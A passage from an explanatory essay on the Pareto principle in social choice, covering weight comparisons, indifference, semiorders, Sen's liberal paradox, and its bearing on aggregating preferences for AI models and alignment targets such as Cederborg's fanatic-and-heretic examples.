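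Baccelli's argument does not show that the methods measure well-being correctly. Relative utilitarianism gives someone with mild preferences about the office as much influence as someone whose health depends on the choice. It may still be a fair way to give people equal influence, but that is a different aim from helping whoever would gain most.

### Rough comparisons

Sen proposed in 1970 that a planner could use partial knowledge of the weights. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) recounts Sen's example of whether the emperor Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If a million Romans each lost as many units as Nero gained, the fire would increase the weighted sum only if Nero's weight were more than a million times the average weight of those Romans. A planner can reject so large a ratio without knowing any of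 the weights precisely.

In Sen's model, the planner considers a range of possible weights and ranks x above y only if the weighted sum for x is higher throughout the range. If every set of positive weights is possible, this is the Pareto test. If only one set is possible, the planner can rank every pair, as a utilitarian would. With a range between these extremes, the planner can decide some of the disputed cases.

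In the office example, suppose that no colleague's weight is more than 1.4 times another's, using the scales in the original table. The case least favourable to W gives Chloe a weight of 1 and Ana and Ben 1.4 each. Moving from Y to W then gives Chloe a weighted gain of 9 and Ana and Ben a combined weighted loss of 8.4, so W is better. The verdict changes at a factor of 1.5, where the loss could equal the gain. If the weights could differ by a factor of two, the loss could be as high as 12, and the choice would remain undecided.

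Pivato's model starts with levels of well-being instead of weights, and it doesn't need cardinal utilities. It compares combinations of a person's psychology and their circumstances, but allows many to remain unranked. In his example, Zara and her family are healthy and safe, while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp. On almost any account of well-being, Zara is better off than Juan. If their circumstances were similar, there might be no answer to which of them is better off.

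Even this crude comparison can support a change that the Pareto test leaves undecided. Suppose a policy would rescue Juan but make Zara worse off, and both would clearly be better off afterwards than Juan is now. The policy isn't a Pareto improvement, because Zara loses, but a planner who gives priority to the worst-off person can still approve it.

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that weak assumptions of this kind can narrow the Pareto-optimal options to a relatively small set. The model has two main requirements. First, it must respect each person's own ranking of their circumstances. Second, whatever one person's situation, some circumstances, however extreme, must leave another person clearly better off than the first, and others must leave them clearly worse off.

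Pivato argues that people already make similar comparisons within their own lives. Someone who remembers being unhappy in an old job, or who considers therapy that would change their personality, compares the well-being of selves with different tastes and beliefs. But Alice remembers her own past and not Bob's, so this is weaker evidence that she can compare herself with him. Extreme cases like Zara and Juan are better evidence because they don't require access to another person's memories.

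More evidence could help with the unranked cases if there is a fact about who is better off that nobody knows, but it would not settle them if no such fact exists. A rough comparison would be enough to allocate the $100 if Alice could not afford food and Bob were rich. If they lived similar lives, the AI would still need another rule, such as splitting the money or tossing a coin.

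## What is lost by ruling out improvements that leave some people indifferent?

A group that accepts only changes that make everyone better off rejects changes that would help some people and harm no one. In a large population, it would reject almost every change, because almost every change leaves someone indifferent. There is still a case for caution, since people sometimes report indifference to a change that harms them slightly.

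Moving the office from S to X benefits Ana and leaves Ben and Chloe indifferent. The group can adopt one of three policies towards such a change:

- Require it. The group must rank X above S, as the strong Pareto principle demands.
- Permit it. The group may rank X above S but doesn't have to. The weak Pareto principle leaves this open.
- Reject it. The group stays at S unless everyone strictly prefers the alternative.

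Neither principle supports rejection. The weak principle obliges a group to favour strict improvements, but it doesn't forbid any others.

### One indifferent person is enough

If a change is rejected whenever it leaves someone indifferent, a person can block it without losing anything from it. Suppose a change has a 99% chance of reaching each of 1,000 people, independently, and benefits everyone it reaches. The chance that it reaches all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Most real changes reach a much smaller share of people. A new pedestrian crossing in a city of a million might help the 5,000 who use the street and make no difference to the other 995,000.

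The city could try to avoid this by asking only the people the crossing affects. But everyone who isn't indifferent to a Pareto improvement prefers it, so the policy would then accept every Pareto improvement, just as the ordinary test does.

Ruling out these improvements also makes the result depend on how people group the proposals. Suppose a donor offers to repair the lighting on each of a town's 100 streets, and residents care only about their own street. If the town considers one street at a time, it rejects every repair, because each leaves the residents of the other 99 streets indifferent. The repairs pass only as a single package of all 100, since even a package of 99 leaves the residents of one street indifferent.

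### What the weak principle allows

A dictatorship satisfies the weak principle because the social ranking follows all the dictator's strict preferences, including any that everyone shares. But when the dictator is indifferent between two options, the rule can rank them either way. If Ben is the dictator and is indifferent between S and X, the only available options, the rule may choose S even though X is better for Ana and worse for nobody.

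The strong principle forbids that choice but still allows dictatorship. A rule could follow Ben's ranking, break his ties by Ana's ranking, and break any remaining ties by Chloe's. It would satisfy the strong principle but still choose Y, Chloe's worst option, whenever Y was available.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to AI systems. They model a system as a function that maps a user's input and the stakeholders' stated preferences to an outcome. Their unanimity condition forbids an outcome if all stakeholders strictly prefer some other possible outcome. Their Pareto efficiency condition also forbids an outcome if some stakeholders prefer another possible outcome and the rest are indifferent between the two.

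One example in the paper is a chatbot that helps school students find university courses. Its ten stakeholders are the educational authorities, the parents' associations and eight institutions. Suppose a student asks about video games, and one college teaches nothing relevant and doesn't mind how the chatbot answers. The other nine stakeholders would prefer an answer that includes scholarship information. Unanimity lets the chatbot leave that information out because one college is indifferent, but Pareto efficiency doesn't.

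Ruling out these improvements also affects measurement. Bachmann and colleagues suggest sampling alternative outcomes and counting how often one reveals a violation. On the student's question, a count of unanimity violations would always be zero, however badly the chatbot served the other nine stakeholders. A developer could therefore improve the score by adding a stakeholder who doesn't care about the answers.

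### The signs of the weights

The difference between the principles also appears in Harsanyi's theorem, which represents the social ranking of lotteries as a weighted sum of individual utilities. On the office scales, moving from S to X adds 2 to Ana's utility and nothing to anyone else's. If Ana's weight is *a*, the move changes the social total by 2*a*. X therefore ranks above S if *a* is positive, ties with S if *a* is zero, and ranks below S if *a* is negative.

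Harsanyi's 1955 argument doesn't exclude the negative weight. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, he assumed only that society is indifferent when everyone is, and in a footnote he suggested adding a strong version of the principle. In *A note on affine aggregation* (1995), De Meyer and Mongin worked out what each condition implies when both individuals and society rank lotteries by expected utility.

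| Condition on the social ranking | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between x and y, so is society | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, society ranks x at least as high | Positive or zero |
| Weak Pareto, if there is a pair that everyone strictly ranks the same way | Positive or zero, but not all zero |
| Strong Pareto together with Pareto indifference | All positive |

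The weak principle doesn't apply directly to S and X, but it still rules out a negative weight for Ana. Suppose the weights are −0.1 for Ana and 1 each for Ben and Chloe. Compare S with a lottery that gives X with probability 99% and W with probability 1%. All three people prefer the lottery. Ana's expected gain is 2.05, and the small chance of W gives Ben and Chloe expected gains of 0.04 each. The social total changes by −0.205 + 0.08 = −0.125, so society would rank the lottery below S even though everyone prefers it. A committee that ranks only the four options could put S above X, but one that ranks lotteries by expected utility can at worst rank X equal to S.

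This argument needs a pair like W and S, which everyone strictly ranks the same way. De Meyer and Mongin give an example without one. In an office version, the group is just Ana, who wants the room cooler, and Ben, who is indifferent between all temperatures. A social ranking that always puts warmer above cooler satisfies the weak principle, because Ana and Ben never both have a strict preference. It also satisfies Pareto indifference. Yet it gives Ana a weight of −1, reversing the only strict preference in the group.

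The strong principle also needs a supplement. Suppose Ana wants the lights brighter, Ben wants them dimmer equally strongly, and neither cares about the colour of the carpet. If society's ranking depends only on the carpet, it satisfies the strong principle, because no change benefits one person without harming the other. But the ranking isn't a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's. Pareto indifference excludes this case by requiring society to be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Some definitions of the strong principle, such as the one in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), include Pareto indifference.

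Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some positive weights fit the ranking. If Ana and Ben have identical utilities, weights of ½ and ½ produce the same ranking as 1 and 0, or 2 and −1. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato gives a condition that fixes the weights up to a common scale. For each person, there must be two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. S and X are such a pair for Ana. A group that ignores improvements that leave some people indifferent discards exactly these comparisons, although they show most directly whether each person counts.

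*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) shows that the weights have the same signs when a rule must use one set of weights whatever people's utilities turn out to be. The proof assumes that society's ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two. A zero weight is more serious under such a rule, because that person's preferences then have no effect on the ranking, whatever they come to want.

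A similar pattern appears when people don't maximise expected utility. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) considers people who judge an uncertain outcome by one quantile of its distribution. Ana might use the median and Ben the 10th percentile, which the outcome exceeds nine times in ten. A social ranking based only on the median satisfies the weak principle but violates the strong one, because it ranks two investments with the same median equally even if Ben prefers the safer one. A weighted sum of these quantiles satisfies the strong principle only if every quantile that somebody uses has positive total weight.

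### How much does a positive weight protect?

Requiring positive weights excludes some bad rules. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) points out that zero weights allow a dictatorship, where all weights but one are zero, and a constant rule, where every weight is zero. But the strong principle sets no minimum weight. If Ben has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of one in a million, X ranks above S, as the strong principle requires, and Ben still gets his way in almost every dispute.

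A tiny weight is also hard to tell from zero when a group's behaviour can be measured only roughly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) allows society to depart slightly from unanimous judgements. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, society's utility for x may fall short of its utility for y by at most ε. This condition holds exactly when society's utility function is within ε/2 of a weighted sum with no negative weights. Relaxing the strong principle in the same way isn't enough to guarantee positive weights. When utilities are bounded, a rule that gives Ana no weight behaves almost exactly like one that gives her very little.

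The strong principle therefore helps Ana when other people are indifferent, but protecting her when they disagree with her requires judging how much weight to give her preferences.

### Does not opposing a change count as supporting it?

Ben can accept the move from S to X without supporting it. The difference between accepting and supporting a change led to a dispute over *Comparing Utilities*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski that Habryka (2020) recommended as a summary of ways to combine utilities. A critic argued that someone who is neutral about a change has no reason to support it, and that asking them to prefer it contradicts their indifference. Demski replied that the strict preference is part of the group's ranking, so nobody has to change their own ranking.

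Demski's reply is right when applied to a group. If the group ranks X and S equally, it has no objection to moving from X back to S, even though that move harms Ana and benefits nobody. The group can rule out the move only by preferring X.

The critic also argued that any rule that approves a change Ben is indifferent to must also approve some changes that harm someone. Demski agreed, because this is roughly what Harsanyi's theorem implies when people disagree and society ranks every lottery by expected utility. But a rule that leaves two options unranked when people disagree about them can rank X above S without ever approving a change that harms someone.

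The critic has a better case if the ranking is Ben's own. If Ben is still indifferent after taking Ana's interests into account, he cannot consistently prefer X. But if he has considered only his own desk, he can still prefer X for Ana's sake. A committee that treats abstentions as votes against a change should know whether its members' indifference already takes other people's interests into account.

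### When the distinction disappears

If nobody is ever indifferent between two options, every Pareto improvement is strict and the three policies agree. The policies can also lead to the same result when people are often indifferent, as long as whoever gains can share the gain.

Suppose a change gives Alice an extra loaf of bread and leaves 99 other people indifferent. She can give each of them a hundredth of a loaf and keep the last hundredth, so all 100 people gain. The general argument starts from any Pareto improvement on x that leaves some people indifferent:

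1. If preferences are continuous, someone who gains can give up a small enough amount of some good and still prefer the result to x.
2. If preferences are strictly increasing, so that more of any good makes a person better off, everyone who receives part of that amount also prefers the result to x.
3. The original change and the transfers together are therefore a strict improvement on x.

So if no strict improvement on x is available, no Pareto improvement is either, and every weakly Pareto-optimal allocation is Pareto-optimal. An economics examination at UC Davis extends this to smaller groups. An allocation is in the core if no group could use its own goods to benefit some of its members without harming its other members. Pareto optimality requires this only of the group that includes everybody. An allocation is in the weak core if no group could use its own goods to benefit all of its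 members. Under the two conditions above, the core and the weak core are the same.

Both conditions matter. *GE Notes* distinguishes preferences for more of every good at once from preferences for more of any single good. If Bob cares only about wine, he has only the first kind, and Alice can't make him better off if all she has is bread. Continuity can also fail. Suppose a customer will buy Alice's loaves only in a batch of ten, so she swaps all her wine for a tenth loaf. Giving away even a crumb would lose her the sale and leave her worse off than before the swap, so she cannot share any of her gain.

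An AI model's responses usually can't be divided in this way. If Ana prefers response X to response S and Ben finds them equally good, a developer can't give Ben a hundredth of Ana's gain. The developer could add a sentence for Ben, but Ana might like the longer response less. Choosing between S and X at random doesn't help either, because Ben is indifferent between them. If Ana could pay Ben 50p, X and the payment together would be a strict improvement on S, but developers don't normally arrange payments between the people whose preferences they use. The choice of policy therefore matters more for model responses than for bread.

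### Losses too small to notice

The cases so far assume that people who report indifference to a change are right that it doesn't affect them. Suppose instead that Ben notices a difference in his utility only if it is at least 1 unit. Ten successive changes each make Ana better off and lower Ben's utility by 0.6. Ben reports indifference each time, so all ten pass the Pareto test, even though together they lower his utility by 6.

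In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce described this kind of ranking and called it a semiorder. With a threshold of 1, a person prefers x to y if u(x) is at least 1 higher than u(y), and is indifferent if the gap is smaller. Luce's example was a long row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may still clearly prefer one end of the row to the other. Strict preference is transitive in a semiorder, but indifference may not be, so a semiorder need not be one of the weak orderings that Arrow assumed.

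Under these conditions, it is dangerous to require the group to favour every apparent improvement, because it would have to favour each of the ten steps. If it instead rejects every change to which Ben reports indifference, none of the steps goes ahead. Under this model, any change that passes gives everyone a gain large enough to notice. But Ben reports indifference to small gains as well as small losses, so ten changes that each benefit him by 0.6 would also fail, and he would miss a total gain of 6.

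A more precise safeguard is to compare each proposal with the original position as well as with the previous step. After two steps Ben's loss is 1.2, so he notices it and the second change fails. The original position has to stay fixed, because if the group resets it every year, Ben can still lose 0.6 a year without ever objecting.

Making people choose between two options, without letting them report indifference, can also reveal small losses. Those with no preference should choose each option about half the time. If they choose the old option 60% of the time, they probably slightly prefer it. Having an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level takes about 200 independent choices. Asking Ben 200 times wouldn't provide independent answers, but asking 200 people in a similar position might. For some changes, measuring the effect itself is easier, such as the noise at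 Ben's desk or the length of his walk.

### When people cannot compare the outcomes

*Share the Sugar* (2024) raises a different problem for requiring these improvements. It shows that two principles about lotteries conflict when some outcomes are incomparable. Under the first, a form of the Pareto principle, a lottery is better than another if it gives some people a better prospect and everyone else an equally good one. Under the second, a lottery can be better only if one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the alternative.

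The conflict can arise in an office. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben can compare a quiet desk with a short walk to work, and adding a free coffee to one option doesn't make either of them prefer it. A coin toss decides what each of them gets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Present lottery | Ana a quiet desk, Ben a short walk | Ana a short walk, Ben a quiet desk |
| Alternative | Ana a quiet desk with coffee, Ben a quiet desk | Both a short walk |

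Both lotteries give each person an even chance of the desk or the walk, but in the alternative Ana's desk comes with coffee. Her prospect is better and Ben's is just as good, so the alternative is better by the Pareto principle. Yet neither outcome of the alternative is better than either outcome of the present lottery, because in every comparison someone has swapped a desk for a walk or the reverse.

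The conflict would remain even if we ruled out improvements that leave some people indifferent. If Ben's desk also came with coffee, both people would have a better prospect, but the outcomes would still be incomparable. The example is a reason to doubt one of the principles for lotteries, or incomparability itself, but not a special reason to reject a change because Ben is indifferent to it.

### When only one person gains

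A change that benefits one person can widen inequality. Suppose Alice earns £50,000 a year and Bob earns £20,000. A change that raises Alice's income by £10,000 and leaves Bob's the same increases the gap from £30,000 to £40,000. Someone who values equality might reject the change for that reason.

The usual reply is the levelling-down objection, popularised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. If inequality is bad in itself, destroying £10,000 of Alice's income would make things better in one respect, even though it would benefit nobody. Some egalitarians accept this but say the loss to Alice can still make things worse overall. They then have to weigh equality against her interests, and may favour the change that gives her the money.

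The reply assumes that Bob is unaffected. If Alice uses her extra income to outbid him for a house, he loses from the change, and it fails the ordinary Pareto test. Comparing their pay would not reveal this loss, though comparing their lives a few years later might. If Bob would lose nothing even in the long run, rejecting the change harms Alice without helping him.

Bob has a better reason to refuse if Alice can share the money. He might hold out until she offers him £3,000, which would turn the change into a strict improvement. If the talks fail, Alice misses out on £10,000 but he is no worse off. He loses this bargaining power if the group adopts every Pareto improvement as soon as someone proposes it. The strong principle doesn't require this, so the group can first consider every way to divide the £10,000.

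### When to reject and when to measure

Someone who lives across the city from a new crossing and never uses the street has no hidden loss for further measurement to reveal, so their indifference is no reason to delay the crossing. Measuring more makes sense when a change could plausibly affect the person who reports indifference. If the change is easy to reverse, the group can try it for a month and then ask that person to compare the result with how things were before.

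Rejecting a change that leaves some people indifferent is easier to justify when it could cause a permanent loss that nobody can measure in time. Suppose a town wants to fell a park's 100 mature trees one at a time, and no visitor would notice the loss of a single tree. If the town only compared the park with how it looked the week before, it would approve every felling, and by the time visitors noticed the difference, it could not put the trees back. The town should ask visitors about the whole plan before felling any trees, and leave them standing if it cannot get a reliable answer.

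## Which preferences should the test count?

The Pareto test uses people's rankings regardless of the reasons behind them. Someone may rank a change low because it harms them, because they dislike how it lets a neighbour live, or because they are wrong about what it will do. Counting every preference means one person can block a change that affects only somebody else, but leaving some out requires somebody to decide which ones.

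### One book and two readers

Preferences about other people's lives can set the Pareto principle against individual freedom, as Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved. Sen's example has two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people considered obscene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
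|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Lewd wants to read the book, but he would rather Prude had to read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. The social ranking must then satisfy three demands:

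1. Lewd prefers reading the book to nobody reading it. The decision is his, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
2. Prude prefers nobody reading the book to reading it himself. The decision is his, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the weak Pareto principle puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

These demands form a cycle, so whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher. Sen's theorem generalises the example by showing that no rule can handle every combination of rankings, avoid cycles, satisfy the weak Pareto principle and give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options. Sen's theorem, unlike Arrow's, doesn't require independence of irrelevant alternatives.

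### Replies to Sen

The cycle disappears if we ignore what each man wants the other to read. Lewd ranks "Lewd reads" first and is indifferent between the other two options. Prude ranks "Prude reads" last and is indifferent between the other two. Moving from "nobody reads" to "Lewd reads" is now a Pareto improvement, because Lewd gains and Prude is indifferent. It is also what Lewd would choose for himself.

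The preferences that this removes are called "meddlesome" in the literature. Sen's own suggestion was to hope that people won't have such preferences, which is different from ignoring them. In an essay for Econlib, the economist Pedro Schwartz quotes Sen's view that freedom depends on "developing values and preferences that respect each other's privacy and personal choices". List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that defenders of republican freedom, such as the philosopher Philip Pettit, cannot easily rely on this solution. In their view, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, so freedom should not depend on having tolerant neighbours.

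Another reply is that the two men could make a deal. Prude promises to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both prefer this to Lewd reading it. Schwartz instead describes a sale. If Lewd owns the only copy, Prude can buy it and lock it away, and both gain if the price is right. This adds payments to the three original options. The exchange of promises needs no payments, but it is hard to enforce because Prude would still rather leave the book closed. Somebody would have to check that he reads it and make him continue if he stops. The deal also violates Sen's condition, because Prude ends up reading the book when he would prefer that nobody did. The reply is a good argument that people should be able to waive their rights, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because it gives up one of the theorem's conditions.

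Sen concluded that "liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle". Someone who accepts this can give up the principle in such cases and let Lewd read the book. The drawback is that both men, the only people involved, would prefer Prude to read it.

Some critics reject Sen's definition of a right. They argue that Prude's right is a freedom to act, so society can respect it by leaving him alone, without ranking outcomes the way he does. This removes the cycle, because there is no longer a social ranking. But if each man does as he likes, Lewd reads the book, and both would still be happier if Prude read it. Others hoped the conflict would ease once the theory let people describe the same events differently. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can still arise.

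### Does the theorem apply to AI models?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to AI models trained on people's comparisons of responses. Mishra concludes that no democratic method of training can respect every user's private preferences, and recommends building models for particular groups of users.

In the paper's example, a model could make three statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) its agenda is complicated and fits neither description. Person A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra puts 3 above 1, lets B decide between 2 and 3, and finds an inconsistency. But these judgements give the ranking 2, 3, 1, which has no cycle. It also satisfies the Pareto principle, because A and B agree only that 3 is better than 1. A cycle appears if A also has the right to decide between 1 and 2, because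 society must then rank 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1.

With that correction the theorem does apply, but it can't establish Mishra's claim that any model trained in this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. It shows that no rule works for every possible combination of preferences, not that every combination causes a conflict.

The theorem also requires choices that are private to one person, such as the colour of someone's walls, which is the example in Sen's paper. If a model gives everybody the same answer about the party, the answer is not private to A or B, and neither has an obvious right to decide it. If the model can answer each user differently, users can each decide what they are told, and Sen's conflict arises only if they also care about what the model tells other people. Mishra mentions a student who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist.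 A setting on the student's own account could prevent that without changing anyone else's answers.

### People who want others punished

The choice of which preferences to count matters more when some people want others to suffer. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines proposals for an AI that acts on the wishes of billions of people. In one, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate on the assumption that chance will settle any vote. This rewards malice, because a person who wants the AI to hurt everyone can demand concessions for not voting that way, and can demand larger ones if the threatened harm is worse.

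One proposed fix is to let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements on a world without a powerful AI, so that nobody can vote to have others hurt. Cederborg replies that in a large group no action would qualify, because anything a powerful AI could do, including doing nothing, would make things worse for someone.

Cederborg's argument requires only two people. Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no such AI than one that doesn't punish them. Dave is a heretic and would rather have no such AI than be punished.

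| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | AI that punishes Dave | No powerful AI | AI that spares Dave |
| Dave | AI that spares Dave | No powerful AI | AI that punishes Dave |

Every powerful AI either punishes Dave or spares him, so one of the two men is always worse off than he would be with no AI, no matter how many designs are available or how much good they would do for other people. This can happen even if views like Bob's are rare. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding Bob's view, the chance that nobody in a population of eight billion held it would be about 0.03%.

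The argument requires that no compensation would make Bob consent. In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic imagined one fanatic and nine heretics with a machine that makes cakes. The fanatic gains one unit from each cake he receives and loses one from each cake a heretic receives. Giving the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic one is a strict Pareto improvement, because the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 units and every heretic gains too. Cederborg's Bob, however, would not accept an AI that neglects its duty for any number of cakes.

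The critic also doubted that Bob would still hold his view after reflection. The proposals use people's extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more and thought longer. Heretics already go unpunished, and Bob puts up with many arrangements that benefit them, so he might come to see his objection as a mistake.

Cederborg answered that Bob's view is a value, not a factual belief, so learning more need not change it. The view also combines common attitudes. Many people would condemn a witness who could safely report a serious crime and chose not to, and many care who holds power, regardless of personal benefit. Some people like Bob might well change their minds, but the reply works only if all of them would. Designers could choose a method of extrapolation that reliably removes the view, but Bob would be horrified by the result, and it would no longer be clear that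 the method identified what he wants.

The test could instead count only what people want for their own lives. It would then ignore Bob's wish to see Dave punished but still count Dave's wish to avoid punishment. An AI that spares Dave and makes life better for both of them would pass.

Removing only the hostile preferences isn't enough. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who each believe that a powerful AI must rebuild a ruined temple. They have different temples in mind, and both temples need the same stones. Neither follower wishes anybody harm, but if each would rather have no AI than one that rebuilds the wrong temple, no powerful AI passes the test.

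Counting only preferences about people's own lives removes the temple dispute too, but it excludes a mother's wish for her son to recover from an illness and a friend's objection to Dave's punishment. The line is also hard to draw, because Bob could say that living under an unethical AI is part of his own life. Cederborg suggests giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. Dave could then exclude Bob's wish to punish him without excluding his friend's concern.

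A new bus timetable would fail the Pareto test if one resident objected to it because it helps people they consider heretics get to work. Economists rarely face this problem because they usually leave such preferences out without saying so. For the test to approve anything in a large population, someone has to filter the preferences first.

### Compared with which future?

The baseline matters as much as which preferences the test counts. The table shows whether an AI that helps Dave and spares him from punishment would pass the test when the group is just Bob and Dave and every preference counts.

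| Baseline | Bob's view of the change | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No powerful AI | Worse | No |
| An AI that does nothing, which Bob finds just as bad as one that helps and spares Dave | Indifferent | Yes |
| An AI that does nothing, which Bob doesn't regard as being in charge | Worse | No |
| An AI that already punishes Dave | Worse | No |

Cederborg's critic suggested the second baseline. Once the AI exists, Bob can no longer object to its creation, only to what it does next. Cederborg replied that at least one person like Bob would see an idle AI as harmless but would consider it a disaster if an active AI spared Dave, as in the third row.

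In the last row, ending the punishment would help Dave but disappoint Bob, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Cederborg gives a more extreme example, in which the baseline is an AI that makes everyone feel that they are on fire. Suppose two fanatics with incompatible religions object to any relief for heretics. Everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, so relieving anyone's pain is not a Pareto improvement.

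Most people would say that Dave is entitled not to be tortured and that Bob is not entitled to have him tortured. That judgement could justify using a world without the punishment as the baseline for measuring Bob's losses, but the preference rankings don't include it. The no-AI baseline needs a similar justification, since it lets each person veto changes from how the world would have been without the AI.

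### What if people try to help each other?

Malice can make agreement impossible, and goodwill can cause problems too. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) shows that one kind of goodwill makes it harder to design institutions that reach efficient results.

Choosing what is best for the other player helps in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. A player always gets more by defecting, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each. But if each chooses what is best for the other, both cooperate and get 3. This is a Berge equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player's opponents could make that player better off by choosing differently. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, no player could make themselves better off by choosing differently.

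The difficulty starts when a planner doesn't know people's rankings and has to design a procedure that works whatever those rankings are. Each person sends a message, and the procedure turns the messages into an outcome. The equilibrium outcomes must be exactly those the planner's rule would select if the planner knew the rankings.

One such rule is the king-maker rule. The first person names one of the others, who then chooses freely. The rule is weakly Pareto efficient, because the outcome is always somebody's favourite, and it isn't dictatorial. With three or more people, a planner can implement it in Nash equilibrium. Savva and colleagues show that it fails under strategic altruism with these rankings:

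| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (king-maker) | a | c | b |
| Person 2 | a | b | c |
| Person 3 | b | c | a |

The rule selects a and b, the favourites of persons 2 and 3, so the procedure needs an equilibrium that leads to each. Suppose person 1 sends their message from the equilibrium for b. In that equilibrium, the others' messages give person 1 the best result they can, given person 1's message, so no other messages from them can produce anything person 1 prefers to b. Since b is person 1's worst outcome, the result must be b whatever the others send. By the same reasoning, if person 3 sends their message from the equilibrium for a, the result must be a. If persons 1 and 3 send these messages together, the result would have to be both a and b, so no such procedure exists.

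The paper's main theorem shows that if people may have any strict rankings, every weakly Pareto-efficient rule that a planner can implement in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial, however large the group. Every rule that works under strategic altruism also works under self-interest, but some rules work only under self-interest. Savva and colleagues call this difference an "altruism tax".

People in this theorem are altruistic in how they choose their messages, but their rankings are still about what they want for themselves. The theorem therefore doesn't show that counting a mother's concern for her son leads to inefficient results. When altruism is part of people's preferences, it can make results more efficient. Savva and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kucuksenel in which more altruism tended to bring the supply of public goods closer to the efficient level. The theorem also assumes that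 the planner has to learn the rankings through the procedure. A planner who already knew them could choose an efficient outcome directly.

### Agreement that depends on a disagreement

Even when people care only about themselves, they may agree on a change because one of them is wrong. The earlier comparison of lotteries assumed that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose instead that Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of a dry summer and Bob thinks there is an 80% chance of a wet one. They bet £100 on the outcome, and both value money in proportion to its amount. Each expects to gain 0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × £100 = £60, so the bet is a strict Pareto improvement by their own rankings. But the bet creates no money, and one of them is certain to lose £100.

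People sometimes agree on a choice only because they disagree about its likely effects. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a duel that both men want to fight because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, if Alice wants her town to become busier and Bob wants it quieter, they may both support a new road because each expects it to have the effect they want.

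In 2014 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a stricter test, no-betting Pareto dominance. A change passes if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone it affects expects to gain, each according to their own beliefs.
- There is some single set of probabilities under which everyone it affects would expect to gain.

The bet fails the second condition. If the chance of a dry summer is p, Alice's expected gain is £100 × (2p − 1) and Bob's is the negative of that, so no value of p makes both positive. The planner can tell that the bet fails without knowing the true probability. The test still allows people with different beliefs to share risks. If Alice is cautious and owns an ice cream stall, she can buy insurance against a wet summer from Bob, as long as some probability would make the contract worthwhile for both.

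However, nobody has to believe the shared probabilities, and they can differ from one change to the next. A bet that fails the test as a whole can therefore pass it in two steps. For example, Alice and Bob first invest in an ice cream stall that earns £60 in a dry summer and loses £110 in a wet one. Then they invest in an umbrella stall that earns £60 in a wet summer and loses £110 in a dry one.

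| | Dry summer | Wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream stall | Alice +£50, Bob +£10 | Alice −£120, Bob +£10 |
| Umbrella stall | Alice +£50, Bob −£110 | Alice +£20, Bob +£90 |
| Both together | Alice +£100, Bob −£100 | Alice −£100, Bob +£100 |

Both people expect to gain from each investment by their own beliefs. Both would also gain from the ice cream stall if the chance of a dry summer were 80%, and from the umbrella stall if it were 20%. So each investment passes the test, but together they are the original bet. A planner who wants to exclude bets has to apply the test to the whole package as well as to its parts.

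### Getting used to less

People can also be right about the facts but want little because they have never had much. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen saw the same problem with judging welfare by what deprived people say they want, since they may have learned not to hope for more.

Suppose Dev, the office cleaner, has always worked in the cold and says he doesn't mind it. If the company started heating the building for him, the test would count no gain, because he reports indifference. If the heating is already on and turning it off would save Ana money, turning it off would count as a Pareto improvement for the same reason, although Dev would end up cold. Unlike the losses too small to notice, his loss could be large, and he would give the same answer if asked again.

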